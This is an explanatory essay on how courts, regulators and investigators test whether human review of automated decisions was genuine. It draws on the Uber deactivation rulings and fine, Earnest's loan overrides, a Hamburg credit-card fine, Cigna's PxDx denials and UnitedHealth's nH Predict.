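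Uber's software looks for signs of fraud by drivers. According to *March 2021*, a case summary from the labour-research foundation WageIndicator, Uber closed an account only after two employees of its risk team agreed. Four drivers who had lost their accounts argued that the decision was automated. The Amsterdam District Court sided with Uber on this point because the two employees made the final decision.

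The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view in April 2023. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London, reports that the judges found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the evidence included no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had contacted after a warning and a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided based on a conversation. A review log would have supplied such examples and figures. Even a short list of conversations, with dates and outcomes, would have been better evidence than a description of the procedure, especially if some drivers had got their accounts back.

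According to the same summary, all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. This statement contradicts Fountain Court's account and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), and may be left over from the 2021 decision.

Uber continued to maintain that people had reviewed the accounts. In a statement quoted in *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023), it described the staff as specially trained to spot behaviour that could put riders at risk and said the court had confirmed their role in the process. This is compatible with the ruling, because employees can handle every case and still add nothing to the software's decision.

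The drivers had sued for information about the decisions. In October 2023, according to Eurofound, a court held that Uber had failed to comply with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

The finding about the reviewers determined what the drivers could learn. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. For those, a company must disclose the factors it considered and their relative weight, and it can't use trade secrets as a general excuse. The same rule applied in a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers wanted details of their fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. A company that proves its reviews were genuine therefore has less to explain, which gives it a reason to overstate the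 human review.

### The 2026 fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, says in its announcement *Automated decisions* (2026) that the main reason was a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated others for low customer ratings. Uber did this from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions, and the Dutch authority's published summary doesn't split the amount between the two violations.

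The court considered what staff did before a driver lost an account for fraud, while the authority considered the automatic block that came first. Even perfect records of the risk team's work wouldn't have answered the authority's objection. Other deployers can make the same mistake if they log only final decisions, because an automatic suspension can cost someone weeks of income before a reviewer sees the case.

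Uber has appealed. A spokesperson told Reuters that Uber strongly disagreed with the decision and considered the fine disproportionate, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). The company said its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. "No longer" implies that it once did, but Uber also denied that permanent deactivation had ever been automated, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Dated records of who reviewed the low-rated drivers between 2018 and 2022 could settle which is right, which Uber's current policies can't do.

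A separate collective claim by WIE International alleges that Uber also sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement, but this has not yet been proved.

### Missing records: Earnest's overrides

The American student-loan company Earnest used models to recommend whether to approve each applicant and at what interest rate. Its written policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. The Massachusetts Attorney General's 2025 settlement with the company, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that until 2018 underwriters could override the models without that approval, and that Earnest had no practice of recording the overrides.

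The investigators relied partly on internal messages in which underwriters discussed colleagues' biases and were sometimes unsure whether to approve an application. Earnest's policy listed five pages of factors to consider but didn't explain how to weigh them. An underwriter might offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, even if the model's score corresponded to a higher rate. Applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different results. A log of overrides would have let Earnest find such differences itself.

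These are allegations rather than findings. Earnest denied them, denied breaking the law, and settled to avoid the uncertainty of a lawsuit. The $2.5 million it paid can't be attributed to missing override records alone, because the Attorney General also alleged that one model variable had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had automatically refused applicants who lacked a green card.

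The settlement requires Earnest to document every lending decision in which an underwriter uses discretion and keep the records for at least four years. Earnest must also monitor these decisions each year for compliance with discrimination law. After a first compliance report, it must send the Attorney General annual reports for three years and hand over raw data about Massachusetts consumers on request.

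### Records too thin to explain a refusal

Earnest recorded its reasons for refusing loans, but the Attorney General alleged that some of them were wrong. An employee who turned down an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used, such as school rank and degree type. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee picked a different one, which Earnest sent to the applicant.

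Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how the lending model reached its decision. A file from this process could mislead anyone who relied on it, even if every field was filled in.

The Hamburg company's software turned down several people's credit-card applications although they had good credit, and the company didn't explain the refusals properly when they asked. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a press release from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, reports a fine of €492,000. The commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, describes the company's answers as too general for the applicants to understand the decisions.

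The commissioner in that case linked the explanation to human review, reasoning that applicants need to know which factors decided their case before they can ask for a person to check the decision or contest it. On that view, a lender with an excellent review log could still be fined if its refusal letters don't explain those factors. Nobody in the case was accused of faking a review. The Hamburg company accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because the company cooperated. The two sides also agreed on wording that explains refusals without revealing legitimate business secrets.

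### Figures that contradict the claimed review: Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna handles some claims through a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* says ProPublica relied on corporate documents and interviews with former Cigna officials. ProPublica also reported that doctors could reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

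Courthouse News gives another of ProPublica's figures, that a single doctor would deny as many as 60,000 claims in a month. This one is informative even if the timing data are wrong. A doctor who spent 200 hours that month on nothing else would have had

200 × 3,600 ÷ 60,000 = 12 seconds

for each claim. The reported average could be ten times too low and the doctor still wouldn't have had time to read the files.

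Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had violated the federal law on employee benefits.

If PxDx only compares the code for a treatment with a list of accepted diagnoses, a doctor might be able to confirm a mismatch in seconds. The August draft of Colorado's rules accepted a similarly narrow check in its store-card example. Cigna's difficulty is that its own health plans required a "medical director" to determine medical necessity, according to Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge*, and members may not have understood that to mean a quick comparison of codes.

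The patients sued in July 2023. The federal court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed three of the plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx hadn't evaluated their insurance claims. These three needed evidence that the process had handled their own claims, which ProPublica's averages couldn't provide. The court also dismissed the legal claims for wrongly denied benefits, with permission to amend them, but allowed the claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members.

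A judge at this stage decides only whether the allegations are plausible, as Courthouse News explains, so Mondaq overstates the ruling when it writes that the court found an abuse of discretion. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), filed that May, the plaintiffs were still alleging that Cigna's doctors had denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". The court had made no finding by then about how long the doctors took or what they read.

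### UnitedHealth and the records that would help

*Cigna can't escape US allegations of illegal AI use* (Swift, 2025) reports that similar lawsuits against UnitedHealthcare and Humana were continuing in March 2025. The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used it in place of doctors' judgement and that it has an error rate of 90%, but that figure is the reversal rate among the few people who appealed denials. UnitedHealth has replied that the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

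The company's documents could help test that reply. If staff treated nH Predict as a guide, they should sometimes have approved longer or shorter care than it estimated, and their notes should explain why. If payment stopped on the predicted day in almost every case, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger argument, although some of those matches could occur because the estimates were accurate.

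### From a missing record to a missing review

When a company has no record of a review, either nobody did the review or somebody did it and didn't file a record. Which is more likely depends on how well the company normally keeps records.

Suppose a landlord receives 100 requests for review, carries out 80 reviews and ignores the other 20 requests. Nobody logs the ignored requests, and the reviewers forget to log some of the reviews.

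| Share of reviews logged | Reviewed but not logged | Ignored | Chance that a missing entry means no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 20 | 83% |
| 80% | 16 | 20 | 56% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 33% |

An investigator won't know what share of reviews the landlord logged but may be able to estimate it from reversals, which leave evidence outside the log. If the landlord signed leases with 20 tenants it had first refused, and only 10 of those cases are in the log, its filing is poor and the other gaps may be innocent. If all 20 are in the log but it contains almost no upheld refusals, the landlord either logs only reversals or ignores most of the other requests. The refused tenants can help settle which is true, because a landlord that reviewed their cases should have sent them a reply.

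The pattern of missing records also matters. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive a certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair-lending policy, and that the officer never received one in writing. If employees had done ten such checks and each had an even chance of producing a written certificate, the chance of having none would be (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. This assumes that each employee remembered or forgot independently, so it would be wrong if they all approved new criteria orally.

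Earnest's overrides show the risk of relying on the log alone. Someone reading only the official records might have concluded that nobody had overridden the models, but internal messages suggested that underwriters had. Age is another innocent explanation for missing records. A European company may have deleted its 2018 reviews because data protection law required it to, and a deletion schedule that predates the dispute would support that explanation.

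The burden of proof can matter more than these probabilities. Under the GDPR, an organisation has to be able to demonstrate that it complied, so it can lose because it has no evidence of a review. Such a loss doesn't prove that nobody looked at the case, but it is fair when the company runs the process and could easily have kept examples, as Uber could.

Plaintiffs in an American lawsuit like the one against Cigna normally have to prove their claims, and a gap in the insurer's files is only part of the evidence. If a party loses electronic records that it should have preserved for the lawsuit, federal rules let the judge tell a jury to presume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them, not if it was merely careless.

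The distinction also affects the remedy. A landlord that reviewed every request but kept poor records needs to keep better ones, whereas a landlord that ignored requests from 20 tenants still owes those tenants reviews, and filling in the log now would not help them.

In a case described in the Hamburg commissioner's annual report, a court refused to infer much from a missing entry. Two hospital employees had opened the electronic record of a colleague who was a patient there, and the hospital's system logged the access. The commissioner fined both employees, and one accepted the fine. The other admitted opening the record but argued that hospital work can justify this even when the system doesn't list the employee as treating the patient.

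After two days of hearings, the local court dropped the case. The judge thought it had not been proved that she was uninvolved in the treatment, and considered it disproportionate to question more witnesses. The commissioner disagreed, pointing out that the hospital itself had judged the access unlawful. The court's caution makes some sense when an individual faces a penalty, but a company that is legally required to document its reviews has less claim to the benefit of the doubt.

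### From a complete file to a real review

The hospital's log was accurate, and neither side disputed that she had opened the record, but the log could not show why. A list of the documents a reviewer opened also can't show why the reviewer opened them.

A complete file is good evidence of a real review only if a careless reviewer would have had trouble producing it. Suppose an investigator initially thinks a real review and a sham are equally likely. Suppose also that 95% of real reviews produce a complete file, and so do 90% of shams, because the software fills in most of the fields. The chance that a complete file comes from a real review is then 95 ÷ (95 + 90), or about 51%, barely higher than before the investigator saw the file. If the form also asks for a relevant fact from the primary evidence, and 95% of real reviews but only 10% of shams produce a complete file with a correct one,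 the chance rises to 95 ÷ (95 + 10), or about 90%.

Uber's requirement that two employees agree may protect drivers less than it appears to. Suppose each reviewer spots half of the drivers whom the software has wrongly flagged. If they work independently, they will both miss the error in only a quarter of these cases. If the second copies the first, they will both miss it in half. The files would contain two approvals either way, so the company would also need to show that the second employee decided before seeing the first one's answer.

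Some sham reviews can be detected only by looking across many files. A patient who obtained the file for one Cigna denial might see a doctor's approval and find nothing wrong. The same doctor's approval on 60,000 denials in a month suggests that the doctor wasn't meaningfully reviewing them. An investigator who suspects this therefore needs workload figures for each reviewer as well as a sample of complete files.

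A fast review can be a good one, but a company that argues this should be able to show that its reviewers take longer over difficult cases and sometimes disagree with the software.

For Uber, that might have meant showing that the risk team had cleared 200 of 2,000 drivers flagged for fraud. That figure would be fairly easy to check, because many of the cleared drivers would have gone back to work and their later trips would appear in records the risk team didn't write.
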